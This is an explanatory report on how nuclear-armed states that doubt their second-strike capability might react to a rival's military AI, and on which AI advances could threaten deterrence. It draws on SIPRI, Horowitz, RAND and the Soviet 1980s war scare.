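# How Insecure Nuclear-Armed States May React to a Rival's AI: Racing, Building More Weapons, Changing Doctrine, Raising Alert and Automating Launch

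## What makes a nuclear-armed state insecure, and what choices does it have?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They keep these weapons mainly for deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening retaliation that no attacker would accept. The strength of that threat depends on how likely the weapons, and the people who would order their use, are to survive the attack. Artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce that likelihood, for instance by helping a rival find hidden missiles and submarines or break into command networks. A government that fears this may react years before the rival has these abilities. Some reactions, such as keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes, could make nuclear war more likely.

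An insecure nuclear-armed state is one that doubts it could still retaliate after an attack, whether or not that doubt is justified.

### Why owning the weapons is not enough

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that nuclear weapons don't deter automatically, because an attack might destroy them before they can be used. Many Western politicians and writers in the 1950s believed that once both sides had bombs and the means to deliver them, attacking would be suicide. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that an attack would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere was assuming that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites,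 in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater itself, each would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

Deterrence therefore depends on the force that would survive an enemy's first strike. A state has what strategists call second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Counterforce attacks are meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or their command system.

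Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. The force has to operate stably in peacetime at a price the state can afford, and it has to survive the attack. The leadership then has to decide to retaliate and communicate that decision. Finally, the weapons have to reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Retaliation fails if any one of these steps fails, and the attacker can watch all six for years before choosing when to strike. So a state with hundreds of warheads can still be insecure. It may trust its missile silos but worry about the link between the leadership and the missile crews, or trust both but worry about the rival's missile defences.

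Decentralising control and keeping many more armed bombers in the air both help a force survive an attack, but Wohlstetter warned that they would also make accidents more likely in peacetime. Most of the ways an insecure state might respond to AI involve the same trade-off.

### From warning to launch

A state makes and communicates nuclear decisions through its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures for ordering and preventing nuclear use. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components in the American system, including satellites, radars, undersea cables and aircraft that serve as flying command posts.

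A Russian intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track it. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) divides the work of the US command-and-control system into four functions: detecting the attack and establishing what kind it is, bringing the president and senior advisers into a conference, carrying the president's authenticated decision to the forces, and keeping control of whatever weapons survive. Nuclear use requires the president's explicit authorisation, according to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook*. Detecting the attack and sending the order take up part of the missile's flight time, which leaves the president minutes to decide.

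American officials hold all this to a requirement called "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a launch order from the president, however damaged the network, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy call this a difficult balance, since measures that serve one demand can weaken the other. Giving submarine captains advance authority to fire if they lose contact with the capital, which strategists call pre-delegation, helps with "always" but weakens "never". Extra locks and checks do the reverse. A state that fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts them off from their forces, has a strong reason to lean towards "always".

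Nuclear-armed states have different command systems. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, contrast the sprawling Cold War networks of the United States and Russia with China's simpler system, which has less old hardware to replace. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centres. This gives them tight control with little infrastructure, but it also raises the worry that a single failure or well-aimed strike could disable the whole system.

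### Stability and escalation

Deterrence should produce strategic stability. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines this narrowly as a condition in which no state has a reason to launch nuclear weapons first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear forces (arms race stability). *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that some scholars use the term more broadly, to mean the absence of any military conflict between nuclear-armed states. When Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan in May 2025, stability failed in the broad sense but may have held in the narrow one, since neither side used a nuclear weapon.

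Crisis stability depends on second-strike capability, because states that trust their ability to retaliate after an attack can wait rather than strike first. In a confrontation, a government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack has a reason to fire them before it loses them. Its opponent can foresee this, and so has a reason to strike even earlier. Even if both prefer peace, either may attack because it expects the other to.

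Arms race stability tends to fail through the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1951. When one state takes steps to make itself safer, another feels less safe and responds. Missile defence is the standard example. The state that builds it sees it as protection, but its rival fears that it could intercept the few missiles the rival would have left after a first strike. Boulanin and colleagues write that a rival usually responds to a new capability by trying to match it, offsetting it in another way, or changing its own doctrine. The choice depends on the rival's technology, money and politics.

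Writers on nuclear war also sort the routes to it by intent. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, give the common scheme:

- Deliberate escalation is a choice. A government may fire first because it believes a nuclear attack is imminent, or because it is losing a conventional war and wants to stop the other side's advance.
- Inadvertent escalation starts with an intended act that crosses a rival's threshold unforeseen. A cyberattack on a satellite may be part of a conventional campaign, but if the victim also depends on that satellite for its nuclear forces, it may conclude that its deterrent is under attack.
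- Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act.

A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has more reason to strike first and is more likely to interpret an ambiguous attack as an attempt to disarm it. It may also have adopted launch procedures that leave nobody time to catch an error.

### The five reactions on SIPRI's list

The 2020 report concluded a two-year SIPRI project on machine learning, autonomy and nuclear risk. Boulanin and colleagues collected what they could find on AI in the armed forces of eight nuclear-armed states, leaving out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. They also ran regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka and a cross-regional one in New York, where AI experts, scholars and arms control practitioners discussed scenarios. They drew on the literature and these discussions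 to list five things an insecure nuclear-armed state might do. It might race to match the rival's AI, modernise or enlarge its nuclear arsenal, change its nuclear policy and doctrine, raise the alert status of its weapons (how quickly it could launch them once ordered), or automate their launch.

The list applies even if the rival lacks the capability, as long as the state believes the rival has it. Strategy depends heavily on perception, and AI is unusually hard to perceive correctly. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one look much the same, and what a warning system can do depends on software that satellites cannot photograph. Like electricity, AI can also be built into almost anything, so a government may know that a rival is investing heavily in AI without knowing what the rival is using it for. The government might therefore overestimate the threat and act on a danger that never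 arrives.

This seems plausible. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly suggests that the mere impression that an adversary can locate warheads and submarines might undermine mutual deterrence. But it takes the idea from a 2018 RAND study that the SIPRI study also drew on, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Boulanin and colleagues called the AI applications that might frighten a state, such as swarms of autonomous vessels that track submarines, "speculative". They expected the latest advances to take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities. That forecast now looks too slow for at least some uses. Saltini and colleagues report that by 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, was calling AI central to modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), while insisting that human judgement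 would remain the final authority. Using AI to process data for one's own command network is far from having a weapon that can disarm a rival, but a rival will still take note of such statements.

The authors and their workshop participants also had doubts about these reactions. Six of the states had published plans for competing in AI, but none of the plans clearly connected AI to nuclear deterrence. Participants thought fear of AI alone was unlikely to lead a state to raise its alert level unless relations were already deteriorating badly. The Soviet Perimeter system is a partial precedent for automated launch, but the authors doubted that any major nuclear power would seriously consider handing over command completely, though they could imagine North Korea being tempted.

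A state's resources also limit its choices. Racing in AI requires money, engineers and computing power. A state that cannot keep up may build more nuclear weapons instead, because it already knows how. Changing doctrine or raising alert levels can be cheaper still, and a government can announce or order these steps quickly. This suggests that the poorer and more frightened a state is, the more dangerous its realistic options are, although nobody has shown that states behave this way.

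It would be hard to show that a state took any of these steps because of a rival's AI, since states take most of them for other reasons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes a year in which New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired without a successor, China continued its nuclear build-up and France announced a larger arsenal. It gives familiar motives: Russia's war in Ukraine, American worry about the size of China's arsenal, and French concern for the security of other European states. If a state enlarges its arsenal after a rival makes progress in AI, the timing alone does not show that AI was the cause.

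### Which states would take the bigger risks?

The SIPRI list describes the options but does not predict which states will choose which. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, comes closer to a prediction in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He argues that the less confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to bring AI into its nuclear forces in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely.

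Automating nuclear forces trades reliability for speed and endurance. An algorithm may spot a launch sooner than a person, and an uncrewed submarine can stay at sea far longer than a crewed one. Either may also fail in ways its designers did not foresee, not least because there are no real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system. A state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from this trade and has strong reason to refuse it, but one that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in the first half hour of an attack might accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly conjectures that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

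A state's insecurity also depends on factors other than confidence in its second strike, including conventional inferiority. A state that expects to lose a conventional war relies on its nuclear weapons earlier, and Horowitz thinks this could explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than states with safer forces.

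Leaders' beliefs about accidents also matter. According to normal accident theory, complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually fail however carefully people run them. A leader who thinks the world got through the Cold War mostly by luck will see AI in the nuclear system as inherently risky, while one who credits planning and training will think the risk manageable. Horowitz adds that users often trust new technologies too much early on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is most dangerous in that period.

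Regime type is the most awkward of Horowitz's predictors, because autocracy could make automation either more or less likely. Autocrats want to control the use of force themselves, which should make them reluctant to delegate anything to a machine. But they also distrust their soldiers, who might refuse an order to launch or turn against the regime. Automation would centralise power by reducing the number of people the ruler has to rely on. Horowitz leans towards the second effect and suspects that autocracies may accept more risk, while democracies tend to treat their trained personnel as a strength.

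He also gives reasons to doubt that any of this will happen. Armed forces want weapons that work, leaders dislike limiting their own choices, and even a state that fears decapitation may balk once it understands how algorithms fail. He says armed forces have only begun to adopt AI, so nobody can yet draw even tentative conclusions with empirical confidence about its effect on nuclear stability. More time may not fully solve this problem, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and their confidence in their own forces is largely secret. A theory with several predictors, one of which can support opposite predictions, could also fit almost any outcome among nine cases. The theory is most useful as a guide to which states to examine first, namely those that are weak in conventional forces, afraid of decapitation and suspicious of their own officers.

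What such a state chooses should also depend on which weakness worries it most, because the five reactions address different ones.

| Reaction | The weakness it should fix | Main way it could raise the risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Racing in AI | The rival's technological lead | Haste puts unreliable systems into warning or command networks, where an error can look like an attack |
| Modernising or enlarging the arsenal | Too few weapons would survive an attack or get through defences | The rival fears a first strike and builds up in turn |
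| Changing nuclear doctrine | The rival may think it can attack without facing a nuclear reply | Nuclear use comes earlier in a conflict, and the rival has more reason to pre-empt it |
| Raising alert levels | An attack could destroy the weapons before they leave the ground | Leaders have less time to recognise a false alarm |
| Automating launch | No leader may be alive or in contact to order retaliation | A false signal sets off a launch that no person can stop |

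## Which AI advances could make a state doubt that it can retaliate?

Nuclear-armed states protect their weapons by putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers, hiding and moving them, and owning so many that some should survive. In a 2017 Belfer Center brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is making silos and hiding places less protective, while arms cuts since the Cold War have left attackers with fewer targets. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

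That change came from better submarine navigation and missile guidance. It made states depend more on concealment, so they put missiles on trucks and submarines, which an attacker has to find before it can hit them. AI matters here because it is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of sensor data.

### Tracking mobile missile launchers

A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries a missile between hiding places. To destroy it, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, recognise it as a launcher, follow it, pass its position to a weapon, and hit it before it drives away. A strike meant to disarm a country has to do this to every launcher within minutes or hours.

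AI helps most with recognising and following mobile missile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which also provides pictures for training an algorithm. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), launchers rarely travel alone because they need guards and most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew for safety, and a rival can monitor the extra vehicles and radio traffic.

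Sceptics think hiding is still easier than finding. MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, modelled sensors working together, including radar satellites, and concluded that simple changes in how crews operate, such as moving in short bursts at night or driving to remote areas, are enough to keep launchers survivable today. Li Bin, an analyst at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was less confident in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007). Li questioned whether a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missiles continuously, but thought the American arsenal so large that the missiles might not survive anyway. An attacker with enough warheads can bombard the area where a launcher might be. AI can therefore help the attacker without pinpointing the launcher, because narrowing the search area reduces the number of warheads needed.

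An attacker that knows exactly where a mobile launcher is may still fail to destroy it, because the truck keeps moving while the weapon is in the air. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) uses a RAND Corporation model to estimate how many weapons an attacker would need per launcher. If the warheads took ten minutes to arrive from a submarine, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones, so destroying 100 launchers would take 300 to 500 warheads. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would cut the number to one or two per launcher, and conventional weapons might be enough if they could arrive within a few minutes.

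An attacker with better image recognition would still have to move its weapons close to the launchers to shorten their flight time. Geist and Lohn warn that a state that saw such forces gathering around it might use its missiles before it lost them.

### What the wars in Iran showed

Iran had no nuclear weapons, but its missile force relied on mobile launchers, and two recent wars tested them. In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, according to *Is the Hunt Back On*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and the next waves contained only tens. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence and had smuggled drones into the country. It also controlled the air, so its aircraft could hit launchers as they emerged from underground bases and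 strike the tunnel entrances to trap the rest, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025).

AI played a more visible part in the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, suggested targets and matched them with weapons. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

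Analysts of North Korea, which relies heavily on mobile launchers, have drawn different lessons. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) notes that the attackers claim to have destroyed hundreds of launchers across both wars, but that outsiders don't know how many Iran had dispersed or how well it had camouflaged them. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* emphasizes that Iran's dispersed launchers and underground depots kept the attackers from destroying its entire missile force.

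None of these accounts separates the effect of AI from the effects of air control and spying. The losses would also matter less to a nuclear force. Losing a third of its launchers badly hurts a country that plans to fire conventional missiles by the hundred, but a nuclear-armed state could still destroy many cities with the remaining two thirds.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so radar, which can find ships and aircraft, is of little use against a submerged submarine. Low-frequency sound travels far, but ocean conditions distort it, noise from ships and other sources drowns it out, and modern submarines are very quiet. Nuclear-powered submarines have so much trouble detecting one another that they sometimes collide.

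AI might help find submarines by combining weak clues from sonar, magnetic sensors that register a steel hull, and radar satellites that look for slight wakes on the surface. The most promising places to look are chokepoints, the narrow passages that some submarines must cross to reach the open ocean. Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and they were noisier than American ones. Lieber and Press write that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Horowitz suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that sensors placed in this gap in advance could again give early or real-time warning of submarines passing through. But these sensors would show only that a submarine had passed, so a rival that wanted to attack it a week later would still have to follow it.

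Experts disagree about how long submarines will stay hidden. The Australian National University's *Will Science and Technology Make the Oceans Transparent* (2020) looked 30 years ahead and judged that missile submarines were likely to lose their advantages. The engineering professor David Stupples expects AI to make submarines unable to move undetected, though still formidable weapons. Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offered a real but incremental improvement. Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond, arguing that the same technologies can help a navy protect its own submarines and that this protection will very likely improve faster than the threat.

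The two more recent studies make the stronger case for the next decade or two, but Sanchez's conclusion applies to submarines that are survivable now, and China's may not be. CSIS describes China's Type 094 submarines as two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters, from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States. The United Kingdom has quiet submarines but no other nuclear forces, so a breakthrough in detection would endanger its whole deterrent.

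### Missile defence

A state may also doubt that its surviving missiles would get through a rival's defences. A defence against intercontinental missiles has to detect the launch, track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads before they land. AI could help predict trajectories and pick out the real warheads. But it would need to learn from reliable data on decoys, which rivals have strong reasons to hide or to falsify during missile tests.

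According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike*, the United States has 44 interceptors for use against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If those chances are independent, firing four at each warhead gives about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, but the stock then covers only 11 warheads. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that a system that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not Russia's, could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. 38 North considers American-made defences such as Patriot to have been highly effective in the Iran war, but they faced shorter-range missiles aimed at a much smaller area.

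CSIS adapted a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate how much of China's land-based nuclear force would survive an American first strike in the 2030s. It estimated that two or three missiles in silos would survive. Even with its mobile launchers on high alert, China might be left with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads. Advocates of stronger American missile defences think a future system should be able to stop an attack of about that size. CSIS still regards an American first strike as very difficult and dangerous, partly because it would use too many warheads if the United States also held half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia.

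### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how these threats combine. Suppose a state has N launchers with one warhead each. The attacker has a chance d of locating each launcher in time and a chance k of destroying it once located, so each launcher survives with probability 1 − dk. The attacker's defences then have a chance m of intercepting each warhead fired. The average number that arrive is:

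Deliverable warheads = N(1 − dk)(1 − m)

Suppose N is 100, m is 0.3, and the state believes that 20 warheads must arrive for its threat to deter.

| Chance of locating a launcher in time (d) | Chance of destroying it once located (k) | Warheads that arrive, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 7 |

An attacker that locates nine in ten launchers but seldom hits them destroys hardly any more than one that locates only two in ten and usually hits them. The state's ability to retaliate is in danger only when the attacker is good at both locating and hitting launchers. If k is 0.9, d has to reach about 0.79 before the average falls below 20.

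The average can mislead. It is a good guide if each launcher's fate is independent, so that finding one does not help the attacker find the others, but a tracking breakthrough would expose them all together. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival's tracking is poor, as in the table's top row, and a 10 per cent chance that a new algorithm has made every launcher visible, as in the bottom row. The average across both is about 54 arriving warheads, which looks safe, but there is a 10 per cent chance that only about seven arrive. For 20 to arrive in that case, the state would need about 286 launchers.

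The state may be unable to tell which situation it is in because, as Winter-Levy points out, a rival could get much better at analysing the data it already collects and nobody would notice.

The rival is also uncertain whether its technology would work. Even if it were 90 per cent sure of success, it would still risk losing its cities to retaliation if the attack failed. For the defender, a 10 per cent chance of being disarmed is enough to cause alarm. A technology can therefore be too unreliable to use and still frighten the state it threatens. Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective capability might be more dangerous than one that works.

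### Conventional strikes and entanglement

Conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces are especially worrying because a threat to use them is far more believable than a threat of nuclear attack. In 2025 Ukraine used small drones hidden in cargo trucks to attack about 40 Russian aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers, at their bases. CSIS cites estimates that Russia may have lost the use of up to 70 per cent of its operational strategic bombers.

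Those bombers were expensive aircraft without hardened shelters. Other targets are much harder to reach. American Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles lack the range to hit silo fields deep inside China, and aircraft waiting for a mobile launcher to appear need control of the air above it. The Maritime Executive's *Conflict With Iran Opens a Missile Defense Gap for China* includes a warning that China's dense air defences could prevent a launcher hunt like the one in Iran.

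Inadvertent escalation is a particular danger where conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, radars, bases or command posts, an arrangement strategists call entanglement. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that the American style of conventional war makes attacks on an opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system likely even when Washington wants to avoid escalation. Some nuclear-armed states have also adopted doctrines that demand more of their NC3, so less damage to it might push them to escalate.

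The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets among those struck in the Iran campaign. If Iran had had nuclear weapons, its leaders would have struggled to tell an attack on the army's communications from an attempt to cut them off from their nuclear forces.

### Cyberattack on command networks

Winter-Levy sees hacking as the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command system, and the hardest to assess. An intruder might blind early-warning sensors or block orders. Even a short delay could help an attacker that was also hunting submarines and launchers. The danger may grow as states replace analogue equipment with digital systems.

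The attacker faces serious obstacles. States run several networks on different frequencies and with different software, and they will use AI to defend them. An attacker that stays inside a network long enough for the intrusion to be useful risks discovery, which could trigger a crisis. The attacker also cannot rehearse on the real network, so it has to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge.

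Some arrangements would also survive a successful hack. China, Russia and the United States have command bunkers at least 700 metres down in solid rock. British submarine commanders carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country.

AI systems became much better at finding software flaws in 2026. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks it unlikely that a rival could simply hack the systems that let a state launch on warning. But Pimpale argues that flaw-finding like that shown by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could help an attacker confuse or delay those systems, or make their operators trust them less. This is an inference from what the model can do elsewhere, since nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a nuclear network. An insecure state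 might still worry, because it cannot be sure it has found all the flaws in its own systems. Progress in code-breaking could cause a similar worry, since missile crews need codes to tell a real order from a forged one.

### Conventional war too fast for leaders to follow

AI could also make a state doubt that it would have time to decide. Horowitz argues that if algorithms speed up a conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. In Iran, Maven could read damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. Time pressure also pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgements.

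Even with fast targeting, an attack can require a slow build-up. The US spent about a month moving ships and aircraft to the Middle East before the attack, and 38 North predicts that the US would need a similar build-up against North Korea. North Korea's leaders would probably have weeks of warning that an attack might come, but much less time to respond once it began. 38 North warns that this could tempt North Korea to act before the build-up was complete.

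Speed also doesn't guarantee accuracy. An American missile hit a school in Minab on the war's first day, killing more than 170 people. A preliminary military assessment attributed the strike to outdated maps that didn't show the building had been converted from military use. It is unclear whether AI contributed. Planners of a counterforce strike would also have to contend with outdated data, and if they overlooked a single submarine, it could destroy the attacker's largest cities.

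### Could very advanced AI end mutual vulnerability?

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang have suggested that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could create a period in which a disarming strike is possible. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this with Edward Geist's view that AI may aid deception more than detection, and so help deterrence hold.

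Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, also think deterrence will probably last. An attacker would have to find hundreds of targets on land and at sea and destroy them almost simultaneously, without a full rehearsal or any margin for error. The defender only has to keep the attacker uncertain about part of its force, which it can often do cheaply. Even very capable AI would be limited by the laws of physics and slow military bureaucracies. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are still not especially reassured, because frightened states may protect their forces in ways that cause accidents.

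Pimpale argues instead that cost has protected deterrence more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses any spending contest. If AI did most of the design and engineering and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defence would win. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, and that the United States or China could then build several huge systems at once. Radar and laser satellites would search for submarines, underwater drones would follow them, and around 100,000 interceptors in orbit would stop missiles that survived the first strike. A first strike would have the best chance in peacetime, when mobile launchers sit in known garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea.

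The cost estimate is the weakest part of this argument. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where making and launching the products takes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending. If AI made all their research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects some savings there, since production includes engineers' time and overpriced components, but it also includes materials, welding and launch operations. The submarine search also has physical limits, because the lasers need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres down.

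A rival would also see thousands of satellites and interceptors being launched and could respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, counters that nuclear deterrents only buy time, and that a state without comparable AI cannot use that time fast enough. Winter-Levy partly agrees, arguing that dangerous windows will open if AI gives one side new advantages faster than the other can adapt, and that a sudden leap in AI would make them more likely. Most of the disagreement is therefore about relative speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani want governments to take a sudden leap seriously even if they think it improbable.

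Experts also disagree about how complete a first strike has to be. Many academic theorists hold that destroying 90 per cent of an opponent's weapons achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty and that weapons that could make this difference are worth having. An insecure state cannot know what losses its rival's leaders would accept in a crisis, so it may worry even about AI that would miss many of its weapons.

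## How did the Soviet Union react when it feared American technology?

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, but over the next few years some of its leaders came to fear that an American surprise attack could destroy most of them. Their reaction is probably the closest precedent for how an insecure state might react to a rival's AI. Much of the evidence comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The US government declassified the study in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

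### What Moscow feared

In the late 1970s the United States announced a new land-based missile (the MX), a new submarine missile (the Trident D-5) and stealth bombers. Soviet analysts thought these weapons were more lethal against missile silos than deterrence required, and concluded that Washington wanted a first-strike force. NATO also planned to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. In January 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told a West German politician that these could arrive in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile from the United States, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018). New radars and satellites had just lengthened Moscow's warning of an intercontinental missile attack from about 13 minutes to about 30. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II would cut the warning to about 8.

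Only 15 to 18 per cent of Soviet missile submarines were usually at sea, and a spy ring had told Moscow how well the Americans could track them. No bombers stood ready for immediate take-off. Most silo-based missiles could launch within minutes, but probably no more than three political leaders could authorise it, and they would have had at most ten minutes to decide. This made decapitation, a strike that kills the leaders before they can order a launch, a serious worry. The leaders were also old and ill, and three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985. The Advisory Board thought that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, may have been hinting in public articles that the military should have some pre-delegated authority to launch.

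In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020) that SDI made Soviet-bloc leaders fear that accurate American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet arsenal and the new defences would stop the rest. Reagan guessed privately that such a defence might take twenty years or more to develop.

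American intelligence later simulated how Soviet planners might have seen a surprise attack. In the simulation, the surviving Soviet forces could deliver about 1,500 warheads, only about a quarter of the 6,100 the planners thought they needed for their wartime objectives. That would still have devastated the United States. By the usual definition the Soviet Union had a second-strike capability, and Ogarkov wrote in September 1983 that the defender would always keep enough weapons to inflict unacceptable damage. The force looked inadequate to the planners because they wanted it to fight a nuclear war as well as deter one.

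### Several reactions at once

The Soviet Union took several of the steps on SIPRI's list, and raising readiness was the most visible. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. By some point between 1982 and 1985, they could launch within 20 minutes. In May 1981 the navy ordered submarines under repair to be ready within 48 hours instead of eight days. Lower-level officials considered this unrealistic because of the strain on maintenance. Bomber crews trained to take off on warning of an attack. In January 1983 Moscow added a new readiness condition for a surprise attack already in progress.

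The military also moved nuclear-capable bombers and artillery closer to NATO and made more of its strategic force mobile. Mobile platforms made up 25 per cent of that force in 1979, and the Advisory Board expected them to reach 75 per cent by the late 1990s.

The Soviet Union also changed its war planning. In August 1981 Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, met the leaders of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, one by one in Crimea. They signed a secret agreement that let Moscow take the alliance to war without consulting the other members. One of its scenarios was a Soviet strike to pre-empt an American surprise attack, although the Soviet Union publicly had a no-first-use policy.

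The Soviet Union automated communications the most, with new networks that delivered launch orders faster. Soviet engineers were also developing Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliation. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, since armed forces routinely modernise. The shorter launch times and the training for surprise attack are easier to attribute to fear.

### RYaN's spies and computer model

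In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss the real risk of the outbreak of war". The resulting programme became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations in NATO countries a list of things to watch, including evacuation plans for leaders, blood banks and the activities of church leaders. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they found nothing new.

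The instructions described the purpose as gaining time for "retaliatory measures". According to the CIA's *The 1983 War Scare*, Soviet leaders were more interested in pre-emption and wanted enough warning to attack the new American missile sites first.

The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. The Advisory Board calls it VRYAN, where the V stands for "surprise" in Russian. The KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. Its database had 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results monthly.

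The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | The danger threshold |

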